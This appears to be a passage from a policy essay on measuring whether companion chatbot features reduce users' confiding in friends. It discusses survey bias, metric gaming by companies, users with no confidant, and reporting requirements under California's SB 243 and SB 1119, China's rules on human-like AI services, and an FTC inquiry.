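Few people can remember exactly how many times they confided in someone last month. If people in every group make the same mistakes, the comparison between groups is still fair, but a difference is harder to detect. For example, if 70% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people and the rest is random error, a test that would need 1,570 people if everyone answered accurately needs about 2,240.

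A feature that changes what people remember is a bigger problem. Someone whose chatbot has spent three months asking about her friends may recall more of her conversations with them, or may want to give the answer its questions seemed to encourage. Either could account for Feature B's extra 0.4. The developer could ask a few hundred randomly chosen people in each group to keep a short diary for a week, as Laurenceau and colleagues did with students, and check whether the diaries show the same difference. The question about face-to-face contact provides another check, because a feature that only reminds people of past conversations shouldn't change how often they see friends.

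If a company rewards its staff for increasing a number, they will look for easy ways to do it. The chatbot might urge people to text a friend something mildly personal, so that users confide more often but say less. The company might also reword the question or stop surveying people who have left. An outside group should set the questions and choose whom to survey, and the company should publish the response rate and all four outcomes. A trick that increases the number of private conversations is less likely to also make people feel closer to anyone.

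A real increase in human confiding can also occur while people's lives get worse. Ruth had little to confide before her diagnosis and a great deal afterwards. If a chatbot made its users more anxious, they might confide in their friends more often because they had more worries to share. Companies should use human confiding together with emotional loneliness to compare features, but should not aim to increase confiding indefinitely.

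### People with nobody to tell

The man in the new city doesn't confide in other people, so Feature A can't make him do it less. If most users were like him, the feature's displacement ratio would be close to zero, and the company might conclude that check-ins are harmless to everyone. The company should therefore publish separate results for people who had a confidant at the start.

In-person contact is the better measure of success for him in the first month. It would be unrealistic to expect a confidant that soon, and spending time with anyone at all would be progress. A version of Feature B that helped him find a local football team might suit him more than one that helped him phone somebody. After a year, the developer can see whether any of his new contacts have become confidants.

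Some people have even fewer options, such as a housebound woman who has outlived her friends. A volunteer visitor might become her confidant, but that may never happen. If a chatbot makes her evenings less lonely and doesn't reduce her time with other people, the developer has no good reason to take it away just because her answer to the second question is still zero. Her loneliness is the outcome to watch, over months as well as straight after a chat.

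### What companies have to report

No reporting rule in California or China requires a test like this. California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027. Each report must give the number of times the company referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The report may contain nothing else, so a company that measured how much its users confide in other people would have to publish the results separately.

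The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could fall because fewer users were in crisis or because the software had become worse at detecting crises.

In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, a law on children's use of companion chatbots. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it limits how long minors can chat and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July also required yearly independent audits and an assessment of risks to children that included evidence from actual use. It would have barred chatbots from discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern. That rule comes close to protecting children's confiding in other people, but it covers only the chatbot's behaviour,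 not whether the child tells anyone. When the bill passed the Assembly at the end of August, LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) listed changes to another section of SB 243 but not to the section on annual reports.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026), address displacement more directly. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must not design such services to replace real social interaction, or damage users' relationships by making them emotionally dependent. They must send the authorities a safety assessment before launch and again on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages,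 how long they use the service, and matters such as complaints and emergency procedures. The summary mentions no measure of whether users see or confide in other people, so it is unclear how an official would establish that a service had replaced them.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) made a broader request of only seven companies. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the harm their chatbots might do to children and teenagers, and how they make money from the time users spend. The study has no specific law-enforcement purpose and does not require the companies to keep reporting. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings yet.

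A company that released Feature A in China would therefore have to include its users' longer sessions in its next safety assessment, but it would not have to check whether they were confiding in their friends less often.
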